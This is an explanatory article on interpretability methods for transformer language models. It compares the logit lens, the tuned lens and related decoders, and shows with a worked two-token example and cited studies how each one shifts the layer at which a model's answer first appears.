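# How the choice of logit lens, tuned lens or patching decoder changes the layer at which an answer first appears

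## What it means to read an answer from an intermediate layer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass vectors of numbers through a stack of layers to predict the next token from the prompt. Only the vector that leaves the last layer has to yield a prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, also turn vectors from earlier layers into predictions to find the layer at which the answer first appears. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page of course material on these methods, gives the example "Miles Davis plays the", for which successive layers yield "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

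A decoder is any procedure that converts a model's intermediate vector into an answer, and different decoders can give different layers for the same answer. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OLMo3-7B, an open model with 32 layers, which continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". The paper reports readings at every fourth layer. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to the intermediate vector, first returns "Guardian" at layer 24. The Jacobian lens, which applies an averaged gradient map before that matrix, first returns it at layer 20. The paper's own method, which runs the vector through the model's remaining layers with part of the attention withheld, first returns it at layer 16. This is one sentence chosen as an illustration, but the earliest and latest readings are a quarter of the model's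 depth apart, even though the model did the same computation each time.

### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. The model's vector at layer ℓ and token position t is called a hidden state, written h(ℓ, t), with layer 0 for the starting vectors. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the blog post that introduced the logit lens, mainly uses a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

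A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + u(ℓ, t)

The residual stream is the running sum at a position, to which each layer adds an update. The update comes from attention, which brings in information from the states at the same and earlier positions, and from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Whatever layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it.

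This additive design is also the reason to expect a middle state to make sense in the output vocabulary. A network could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the output matrix would then fail to decode its middle states. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this: a layer that only adds to its input tends to keep the same coordinates, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. These tendencies do not guarantee that layer 10 and layer 48 use the same coordinates.

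After the last layer, L, a final normalization N rescales the state to a standard size. The unembedding matrix then turns it into scores. It has one row w(v) for each vocabulary token v, and the inner product of that row with the normalized state is the token's logit:

z(v) = w(v) · N(h(L, t))

Softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all tokens u

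Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The model predicts a next token at every position of the prompt. The next word of the text comes from the prediction at the last position, which here holds the token "is". The software appends each new token to the text and runs the whole model again.

### A model with two tokens

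The decoders are easier to compare on an invented model small enough to work out by hand. Its vocabulary is "Paris" and "Rome", each hidden state has two numbers, and it has two layers and no normalization. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome, so the two numbers in a final state are the logits for Paris and Rome, in that order. In the data, 80% of prompts are about the capital of France and 20% are about the capital of Italy. The hidden states at the last position are as follows.

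| Layer | France prompt (80%) | Italy prompt (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 (final) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

At layer 0 the two states are identical, because both prompts end in the same word and attention has not yet added information about the country. Layer 1 separates them, and layer 2 then adds (2, −2) to the France state and (−2, 2) to the Italy state. For a France prompt, the final logits are 2 for Paris and 0 for Rome, so softmax gives Paris a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. Rome gets the same probability on an Italy prompt.

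### Four choices behind an emergence layer

The emergence layer is the first layer at which a given decoder, under a stated criterion, returns the answer. Before a researcher can compute one, somebody has to settle which answer is meant, the correct one or the one that the model ends up giving. After that the number depends on the decoder D, the token position t, a criterion C that counts a reading as a hit, and a rule about persistence. The rule can ask for the first hit or for a hit that lasts:

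first crossing = the smallest ℓ for which D(h(ℓ, t)) meets C

last crossing = the smallest ℓ for which D(h(k, t)) meets C at every layer k from ℓ to L

Decoders range from the model's fixed output matrix to probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled states. Different decoders can first detect the same concept at widely separated layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tracks a family of "sequence" concepts in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. A nonlinear probe's score passes 0.5 at layer 1, while the score of a linear reading aligned with the output passes 0.1 only at layer 19. Because the two results use different thresholds as well as different decoders, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the 18-layer gap.

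Even at a fixed layer, the answer that can be read depends on the token position. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a small scoring function on last-layer states from Qwen3.5-4B's written reasoning about puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the function picked the right candidate 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy reached 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A position inside the prompt can also yield something other than the next word. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), decoding the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives "France" first and "Paris" third.

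"Paris" has then emerged at "Tower" under the top-3 criterion but not under top-1. In 2020, nostalgebraist printed both the top guess at each layer and the rank of the model's eventual choice, because an answer may be in the top ten long before it ranks first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a twelve-layer model in which the right token might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first only at the last layer. The result also depends on which tokens the answer is ranked against. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and checked at each layer whether the correct relation ranked first in the whole vocabulary and whether it ranked first among fourteen relation words. The second test is easier to pass because it excludes commas, word fragments and other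 irrelevant tokens.

A probability threshold is useful for early-exit systems, which stop the computation once an answer looks ready and must go by confidence because they don't know the final token in advance. Gu and colleagues measured both top-token agreement and confidence-based exit with the same decoder on SmolLM3-3B. On average, the decoder's top token matched the model's final choice throughout the last 82% of the layers. They then set a probability threshold for 95% agreement with the model, and exiting at that threshold would have skipped only 45% of the layers. (The exit is hypothetical because this decoder has to run the later layers anyway.) With the same decoder, the answer therefore appears about a fifth of the way up when judged by the top token, but a little past the middle when judged by the probability threshold.

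In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) take the option that the model finally picks on multiple-choice questions, track its average rank among the options under the logit lens, and choose the layer where that rank improves most. This is layer 25 for their Qwen model on all four datasets, and layer 18 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B on three of the four. They interpret it as the point where the model commits to an answer, but any falling curve has a steepest step, whether or not the answer stays the same afterwards. The Qwen results fit their interpretation well, with an average rank of 1.01 after the layer on one dataset. The Llama results do not always fit it. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the average rank after layer 18 is still 1.97 out of four, so on many questions the eventual choice was not yet ranked first.

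Persistence is easiest to see on an invented trajectory. Suppose one decoder reads one position of an eight-layer model and gives "Paris" these ranks and probabilities:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "Paris" | 1200 | 40 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Under the top-1 criterion, the first crossing is at layer 4, but "Paris" loses the lead at layer 5 and regains it for good at layer 7, the last crossing. Under top-5, the first and last crossings are at layers 3 and 6. If the criterion is a probability of at least one half, both are at layer 8. The decoder is the same in all three cases, so two papers that use different lenses and different persistence rules may report layers far apart for reasons that have little to do with the lenses.

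Much of the literature uses the last crossing, called saturation. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) defines the saturation layer as the one after which the top token stays the same, and extends the definition to lower ranks. In its example, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) counts saturation events by layer. In a 24-layer GPT-2, 34% occurred in the last layer and 15% in the one before it. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model, nearly 14% occurred in layer 3.

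A last crossing can only be identified in retrospect, as *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) points out for models that predict entries in tables of data. It classifies a trajectory as a "transient switch" if the prediction reaches the final class, leaves it and comes back, as "Paris" does above. Figures in *Darkness Visible* (2026) can be used to calculate how often a language model drops a correct token for good. The paper applies the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained translator for each layer, to 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer model. For 53% of the tokens, the correct continuation never ranks first at any layer, so for the other 47% it ranks first at least once. It ranks first at the final layer for only 39%. Roughly 8% of all tokens therefore have a first crossing but no last crossing, because the correct continuation ranks first at some layer but not at the final one.

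Some conclusions hold for both first and last crossings. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, also used the tuned lens but preferred the first crossing, as a measure of the least computation that a token needs. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top guess around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. The order was the same when they repeated the analysis with last crossings. It is less certain what an early first crossing shows. At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top guesses came from the ten most frequent tokens, and the final layer overturned almost 80% of those guesses. A determiner may lead at an early layer because it is likely in any sentence.

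### Decodable, used and settled

Papers usually report an emergence layer to support another claim. "The answer has emerged by layer 20" can mean that the right decoder can recover the answer from the layer-20 state, that the model's later layers use it, or that it will no longer change. These are separate claims, and a decoder alone directly tests only the first.

In the two-token model, the answer is recoverable from layer 1 on, because the state (0, 2) occurs only with France prompts and (2, 0) only with Italy prompts. Anyone who knows the table can read off the capital without error, but a given decoder may not. Being able to recover the answer also does not show what the model does with the information.

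Evidence that a model uses a piece of information has to come from an intervention, in which the researcher alters a hidden state and watches the output. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for traces of a conversation partner's expertise in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% by chance. But when they injected the difference between two levels at that layer, a readout at the last layer moved only 1% of the way from one level to the other. The same procedure at layer 36 moved it 86% of the way, and by layer 40 the probe was close to chance. The study covers one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, so the layer numbers may not apply elsewhere, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar mismatch in tiny two-layer models, where deleting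 an easily decoded variable had almost no effect. Conversely, Lincroft and colleagues warn that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

An answer can also be readable at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. On the longest family stories of Curth and colleagues, the logit lens found the correct relation in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but in only 10% at the final layer, where a blank often ranked first. They suspect this happened because the prompt format was not the one the model had learned to expect. Han and colleagues found a related problem in written reasoning. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, their scoring function recovered that candidate 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, which is barely above chance. They do not present this pattern as general, because the final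 answer was easier to decode than the wrong candidate in another model, with a different task and readout method.

The claim that an answer "will no longer change" is the hardest of these to pin down. It is meaningful only if somebody specifies a disturbance, such as inserting a state from another prompt at layer 20, and checks whether the answer stays the same. Without a disturbance, every answer is settled before layer 1 has run, because the layers are deterministic and the prompt fixes the final prediction. Gu and colleagues similarly point out that a decoder that carries a state and its context through all the remaining layers returns the model's own output at every layer, including layer 0.

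## The logit lens: reading with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. It applies the model's final normalization N and its unembedding matrix to the state at layer ℓ, which gives each vocabulary token v the score

zℓ(v) = w(v) · N(h(ℓ, t))

The method needs no training, because the model already contains both components.

### Setting the later updates to zero

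Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive this formula from the model's own computation. The final state is the state at layer ℓ plus every update that comes after it:

h(L, t) = h(ℓ, t) + u(ℓ+1, t) + … + u(L, t)

The model's actual score for a token is therefore

z(v) = w(v) · N(h(ℓ, t) + u(ℓ+1, t) + … + u(L, t))

The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero. Reading layer 20 of a 32-layer model this way gives exactly the prediction the model would make at that position without layers 21 to 32. At the last layer, no later layers remain, so the lens returns the model's own output. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which reads states with both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, leaves out the last layer because the two lenses are identical there.

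Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while removing any other made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. They also compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a change to the residual state would worsen the prediction fastest. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly away from that direction. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in size, but it was far stronger than between random vectors. Layers thus tend to improve a prediction already partly present in the residual state.

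This evidence best supports using the lens near the end of the network. At layer 31 of 32 the lens drops one update, while at layer 8 it drops 24, and a model that still works after losing any one layer may fail after losing 24 at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the lens as highly informative for the final third of a network but often unintelligible in the early layers.

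Even one missing update can reverse a reading. Applied to the two-token model, the logit lens gives these probabilities:

| Layer | France prompt: Paris / Rome | Italy prompt: Paris / Rome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.12 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.12 |
| 2 (final) | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.88 |

On a France prompt, the logit lens gives Rome with a probability of 0.88 at layer 1 and first gives Paris at layer 2. Paris can already be recovered from the layer 1 state, but it is encoded in coordinates that the output matrix maps to Rome. Layer 2 swaps the coordinates for the two cities.

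### The original findings in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist described a typical progression through the layers. The earliest ones often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right part of speech or register, and later ones gave better guesses, often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. Some of the intermediate guesses were sensible but wrong. After "model with 175", in a passage about GPT-3, the lens returned "million" for a while before the model settled on a comma. (The text continued with "billion".)

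One of the post's examples is a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but under the lens the word ranks poorly until the last few layers. nostalgebraist concluded that the model keeps some representation of the word and retrieves it only at the end. That may be right, since the word has to reach the last position through attention, which could happen in a late layer. But the logit lens cannot distinguish this from the word arriving much earlier in a format that the output matrix does not match, because both would produce the same readings.

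nostalgebraist was also surprised that the early layers almost never returned the input token, and suggested that GPT-2 converts its input into predictions almost immediately. This does not hold across the whole GPT-2 family. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2-large, a 36-layer version, on the fragment "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer". After the first layer, the top prediction was the input token at five of the eight positions. At the word "architecture" it remained "architecture" through layer 10.

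The post presented the lens as a partial view of what is in the states. A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, that had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

### Failures in other models

The lens works much less well on GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar in design to GPT-2. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted nothing useful from these models and proposed a variant that also runs the model's last layer. This variant helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, using a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, they found no interpretable prediction before layer 21.

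The readings are worse without the last layer. In Chen and colleagues' test, the plain lens returned "Supporters" at all eight positions of their fragment through layer 20 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. None of the model's eight final predictions appeared before layer 31, and five appeared only at layer 32.

GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-2.7B both end up predicting "which" after the comma in this fragment, but the logit lens first returns it at layer 8 of 36 in GPT-2-large and at layer 32 of 32 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. This is a single example, but it shows that comparing emergence layers between models can mislead even when the decoder, prompt and answer are the same, because the output matrix may suit the middle states of one model and not those of the other.

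The logit lens fails in a different way on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models. Belrose and colleagues found that its top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation in more than half the layers. This could happen in a model that, like GPT-2, uses one matrix both to look up the starting vectors and to score the outputs. In such a model, a state that has moved little from its starting vector will tend to score highest for its own input token, so a prediction that repeats the input token may only mean that the layers have not yet changed the state very much.

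### Why early states do not fit the output matrix

The logit lens replaces the missing updates with zero, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Belrose and colleagues point out that the later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and that the network may come to rely on that average as a constant. In the two-token model, the average update at layer 2 is (1.2, −1.2), but the lens uses (0, 0).

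The directions themselves can also change. Representational drift means that a model represents the same feature differently at different layers, so that the direction for "Paris" at layer 10 need not be the one that the output matrix expects. Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of dimensions in the hidden state varies together across texts. For two layers with covariance matrices A and B, they computed

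similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The similarity is 1 if the two matrices are proportional. In Pythia-12B, it fell as the number of layers between A and B grew, and the covariance at the final layer often changed sharply from the layers before it. This is indirect evidence for drift, because covariance can also change when a layer adds new information without moving the old. It does show that the final layer's output matrix receives states with a different structure from those in the middle of the network. Gupta and colleagues gave this kind of mismatch as their reason for using the tuned lens, whose trained translators are meant to correct it.

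A few dimensions with very large values can distort logit lens readings. In Pythia-12B, layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions whose variance is so large that they dominate the covariance and hide the smooth drift until they are removed. Some layers have more of these dimensions than others. They affect the lens because the normalization rescales the whole state. If one number is 100 and the rest are near 1, rescaling makes the rest very small, and each token's score then depends mostly on its entry for that one dimension. If that number is large at every position, the same few tokens get high scores everywhere. This is one possible cause of the repeated "Supporters" in GPT-Neo, although the readings alone cannot confirm it.

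### Measuring the bias

A lens that returns the same token everywhere is an extreme case of bias. To measure bias in general, Belrose and colleagues average the probability of each token over all the positions in a dataset. Let p(v) be this average for the model's final output, and qℓ(v) the average for the lens at layer ℓ. The lens is unbiased at that layer if the two are equal for every token. Otherwise, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

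bias(ℓ) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / qℓ(v)), with the sum over all tokens v

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the variant that keeps the last layer. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens gives tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own token frequencies. Other tokens receive too much. By comparison, the final output of Pythia-160M has a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to that of Pythia-12B, a model about 75 times its size.

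Belrose and colleagues see this as a problem for interpreting the lens's successive predictions as beliefs that the model updates on new evidence. A rational agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a known direction, because it would already have reason to move them. But an observer who knows a lens's bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers without looking at the prompt.

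Bias also distorts emergence layers unevenly across the vocabulary. If the lens underestimates a token's probability, that token needs a stronger signal to rank first, so it will seem to emerge late. A token whose probability is overestimated may rank first at an early layer on almost any prompt. If nouns appear later than determiners under a biased lens, the bias may explain part of the gap.

However, the measure can miss errors that cancel out, because it only compares averages. In the two-token model, the lens at layer 1 gives Paris an average probability of 0.27, against 0.73 in the final output, which makes a bias of 0.65 bits. If the prompts were split evenly between the two countries, both averages would be 0.5 and the bias would be zero, even though the lens would still favour the wrong capital on every prompt.

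### Late answers and false answers

The lens can make two errors about when an answer emerges. It can show the answer too late, because the state already holds the information in a format that the output matrix does not match. It can also show a token that the state does not represent. Both errors occur at layer 1 on the France prompt, where the lens misses Paris and returns Rome with high confidence.

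A late reading is a less serious error than an early one. If the lens first gives "Paris" at layer 24, and the reading is sound, researchers can use layer 24 as an upper limit on where the answer becomes decodable, which may be much earlier. The late reading is misleading only if they treat the absence of "Paris" at layer 23 as evidence that the model has not yet computed the answer.

False readings are a bigger problem because they can also make an answer seem to appear too early. Suppose the text "It was very" continues with a second "very". A lens that echoes its input would return the correct token from the first layer on, before the model had done anything to predict the repetition. Similarly, if the correct next token were "Supporters", the plain lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B would probably seem to find it at layer 1.

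A correct reading at a given layer shows at least that the normalized state there scores higher for the answer than for any other token, and that the model would output the answer if it stopped at that layer. The lens has no parameters trained for decoding, so it cannot have learned the answer from separate examples, as a probe might. But the output matrix and the normalization can still favour some tokens whatever the prompt is. A researcher can check for this by running the lens on prompts with other answers. If "Paris" ranks first at layer 20 for questions about France, and other capitals rank first at layer 20 for questions about other countries, the states at that layer must differ in a way that changes which token the output matrix scores highest.

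### Other ways to truncate the computation

Setting the later updates to zero is one of several ways to cut the computation short. Chen and colleagues show this with jets, which are a generalization of truncated Taylor series. A Taylor series approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there, plus a term for its slope, plus terms for its curvature and so on. Here the function is the model's output step, normalization followed by the unembedding matrix, which they call Dec. They expand it around the intermediate state and evaluate the result at the final state:

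Dec(h(L, t)) ≈ Dec(h(ℓ, t)) + D · (h(L, t) − h(ℓ, t)) + …

D is the matrix of first derivatives of Dec at h(ℓ, t). Keeping only the zeroth-order term gives the logit lens. Adding the first-order term gives a first-order lens, and adding further terms gives higher-order lenses.

The choice of order greatly changes the layer at which an answer first appears. On the same fragment and the same GPT-Neo-2.7B, the first-order lens returns five of the eight final predictions from layer 1 onwards. One of these, "which", appears in the logit lens only at layer 32. The second-order lens gives different readings again. After "neural", its top token at layer 1 is "nets", while the first-order lens already gives the model's final prediction, "network".

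Chen and colleagues find the higher-order readings more meaningful for this model, and suggest that they may pick up indirect effects of early layers that the logit lens misses. Across 100 sentences, the first-order scores were also closer to the model's final scores than the logit lens scores were, which they take as a sign that the method may be more faithful. That inference calls for caution, because the formula guarantees some of the agreement with the final output. The difference h(L, t) − h(ℓ, t) is the sum of all the later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero, so a first-order lens uses the model's finished computation to read an unfinished state.

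The two-token model has no normalization, so its output step is linear and the first-order expansion is exact. At layer 0 the state on a France prompt is (0, 0), and the later updates add up to (2, 0). The first-order lens adds these updates to the state and gives Paris a probability of 0.88. On an Italy prompt it starts from the same (0, 0) and gives Rome 0.88. Paris and Rome would then both emerge at layer 0, even though the two states are identical there and contain no information that distinguishes France from Italy.

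## The tuned lens: a trained translator for each layer

The tuned lens keeps the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix, but first passes the intermediate state through an affine map, which multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, trained one such map for each layer and called it a translator. The score for token v at layer ℓ is

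zℓ(v) = w(v) · N(Aℓ h(ℓ, t) + bℓ)

The bias term bℓ can stand in for the average of the missing updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix Aℓ can correct for representational drift by rotating and stretching the state. If Aℓ is the identity matrix and bℓ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

### Training the translators

Training changes only the translators and leaves the model as it is. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution qℓ at the same position:

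loss(ℓ) = average over positions of Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / qℓ(v)), with the sum over all tokens v

Unlike the bias measure, this loss compares the two distributions at every position, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel out.

The translators are trained to match the model's own prediction, not the true next word. A probe trained on true next words might learn facts from its training text that the model never uses. The tuned lens's loss doesn't reward this. If the model ends up naming the wrong capital, the lens scores best by naming the same wrong capital. The tuned lens is therefore used to find the layer at which the model's own answer first appears, whether or not that answer is correct. But a translator can still learn which tokens are common or what the later layers usually do, and either could make an answer appear early.

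Each translator starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues then ran 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate that fell linearly from 1.0. Each step used 2¹⁸ tokens, about 66 million in all. Where they could, they took the text from the validation set of the model's original training data and used a separate part of it for evaluation. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

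An alternative to translators is to train a new output matrix for every layer. For the 48-layer GPT-2, each of those matrices would have 80 million entries, while a translator's matrix has 2.6 million. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that new output matrices needed considerably more training and often ended up with worse predictions.

Layer 1 of the two-token model shows what training can correct. With the identity as translator, the lens reads the France state (0, 2) as Rome with a probability of 0.88, while the model's final distribution gives Paris 0.88. The loss on a France prompt is therefore

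0.88 · log₂(0.88 / 0.12) + 0.12 · log₂(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ 2.2 bits

and it is the same on an Italy prompt. A matrix that swaps the two numbers, with a bias term of zero, brings the loss down to nothing:

A₁(0, 2) = (2, 0) and A₁(2, 0) = (0, 2)

The translated states are identical to the final ones, so the tuned lens gives Paris a probability of 0.88 at layer 1 on a France prompt. The emergence layer is therefore 1, one layer earlier than under the logit lens, although the model and its hidden states are the same. Layer 2 performs the same swap, so it is debatable whether the translator translates the answer or computes it. At layer 0 both states are (0, 0), so no matrix can change them and the reading depends only on the bias term.

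### The 2023 results

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 20 billion parameters, mainly by measuring perplexity, which is how uncertain a predictor is about the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had a much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family they tried. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it was also significantly less biased, and it gave readable predictions in layers before 21, while the logit lens gave none in those layers.

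We should expect the tuned lens to improve somewhat on the logit lens, because the logit lens is one of the translators that training can choose. The fact that such a simple correction was enough is more informative. An affine map applies the same matrix and constant to every state at a layer, so if its readings of two prompts differ, the information behind that difference must already be present in the states in a fairly simple form. This information need not be the answer itself, because a matrix can also turn the direction for a country into the direction for its capital.

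A further experiment measured the transfer penalty from layer ℓ to layer k, which is the increase in prediction error when the translator trained for ℓ is applied to states from k. In Pythia-12B, these penalties were mostly low, especially between neighbouring layers. They were larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and penalty. This supports drift, the change in the structure of the states across layers, as an explanation for the logit lens's failures. Some of the pattern comes from the outlier dimensions that appear early in this model, because translators trained on layers with those dimensions did worse on layers without them than the reverse.

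The low penalties between neighbouring layers also matter for identifying where an answer first appears. Each layer has its own translator, so a word might seem to emerge at layer 12 only because that layer's translator differs from layer 11's. If the two translators are nearly interchangeable, a sudden change in the reading more probably reflects a change in the state. However, the penalties are averages, so a small difference between translators could still affect the reading for a single word.

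Translators trained on LLaMA-13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as translators trained on Vicuna itself. Using the LLaMA translators raised the divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general web text and made no significant difference on a dataset of conversations. Researchers can therefore use the same translators to compare emergence layers before and after fine-tuning.

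The experiment closest to measuring when an answer appears used prediction depth, the layer after which the model's top choice no longer changes. Belrose and colleagues compared the prediction depth of multiple-choice questions in Pythia-12B with the point in training after which the model's answer to each question stopped changing. They assumed that questions learned later should also need more layers. With the tuned lens, the two measures correlated positively on all 11 tasks reported. The correlation was stronger than with the logit lens on eight tasks and weaker on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. On two of the eight, the logit lens gave a negative correlation. For example, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same. Changing the lens can therefore change which questions seem to need more layers,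 as well as the layer at which each answer appears.

### Checking that the lens and the model depend on the same directions

A trained decoder can rely on features of the hidden state that have no effect on the model's output. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in two ways. The first, causal basis extraction, finds the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output and checks whether they also affect the model's.

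1. Choose a direction d of length one, and erase it from a state h by replacing the amount of d in h with its average over a dataset. If m is the average state, the erased state is h + ((m − h) · d) d.
2. Define the influence of d on the lens as the average divergence between its distributions before and after the erasure.
3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The search used 131,072 tokens.
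4. Erase each direction from the model's own hidden states at that layer, at all positions at once, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the final distribution moves.

The erasure replaces a component with its average rather than zero because the component may be large and nearly constant. Setting such a component to zero would disturb the computation and make the component look informative when it acts only as a constant.

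In the two-token model at layer 1, the first direction found separates (0, 2) from (2, 0). The average state is (0.4, 1.6), and erasing this direction turns both states into that average. The tuned lens then gives Paris 0.77 on every prompt, which is a small change for France and a large one for Italy. The direction's influence is 0.32 bits. If layer 2 swaps the coordinates of any state it receives, the model's output changes by the same amount. The perpendicular direction has no influence on the lens's output or the model's, because the two coordinates add up to 2 on every prompt.

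At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens and a weak one on the model. The reverse occurred to a small degree, since erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

A lens can pass this test and still be wrong. In the two-token model, the logit lens depends on the same direction to the same degree as the model, but it names the wrong capital. The second test, stimulus-response alignment, therefore checks whether the lens and the model change in the same way:

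1. Take the ten most influential directions at a layer.
2. At one token position, replace the part of the hidden state that lies along these directions with the corresponding part from a different, randomly chosen text.
3. Record the resulting change in the log-probabilities under the lens, which is the stimulus S.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered state and record the change in its final log-probabilities, which is the response R.
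5. Compute the cosine similarity of the two changes:

alignment = ⟨S, R⟩ / (‖S‖ ‖R‖)

The calculation weights each token by the probability the model originally gave it, so that thousands of rare tokens do not dominate the result. An alignment of 1 means the lens and the model move in the same direction, and −1 means they move in opposite directions.

If the France state at layer 1 receives the component from an Italy prompt, the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome. The tuned lens's prediction also changes from Paris to Rome, giving an alignment of 1, while the logit lens's prediction changes from Rome to Paris, giving an alignment of −1. The differences were much smaller in a real model, Pythia-160M, where alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. For both lenses, alignment was higher at later layers.

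These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens reads features that the model's output depends on, but they cannot show at which layer an answer first appears. Suppose the layer-1 state contained only the country, and layer 2 looked up the capital. Replacing "France" with "Italy" would still change the model's output from Paris to Rome, and the output of a translator that had learned which capital goes with which country would change in the same way. Both tests would give a perfect result at layer 1, before the model had retrieved any capital.

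The results are also averages over ordinary text. The most influential directions may separate nouns from verbs or common words from rare ones, and a high correlation for those directions is little evidence that "Paris" in particular is already present at layer 18. The tests also give the least support where it is most needed, for the earliest readings, because alignment was weakest in the early layers.

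### A shift of about six layers

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) compares the two lenses on a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. Unlike in a standard transformer, most of the model's internal units work as detectors with values between 0 and 1, and training pushes those values towards 0 or 1. The model continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst".

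Words related to this contrast appear only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens, half the model's depth earlier. At layer 3, the feed-forward update promotes "worst", among other words. At layer 5, the feed-forward update yields "opposite", and the attention update yields "ever", "imaginable" and "possible", which tend to follow a superlative. Oskin's interpretation is that the middle layers compute an abstract structure, a superlative and its opposite, and the last layers determine the word.

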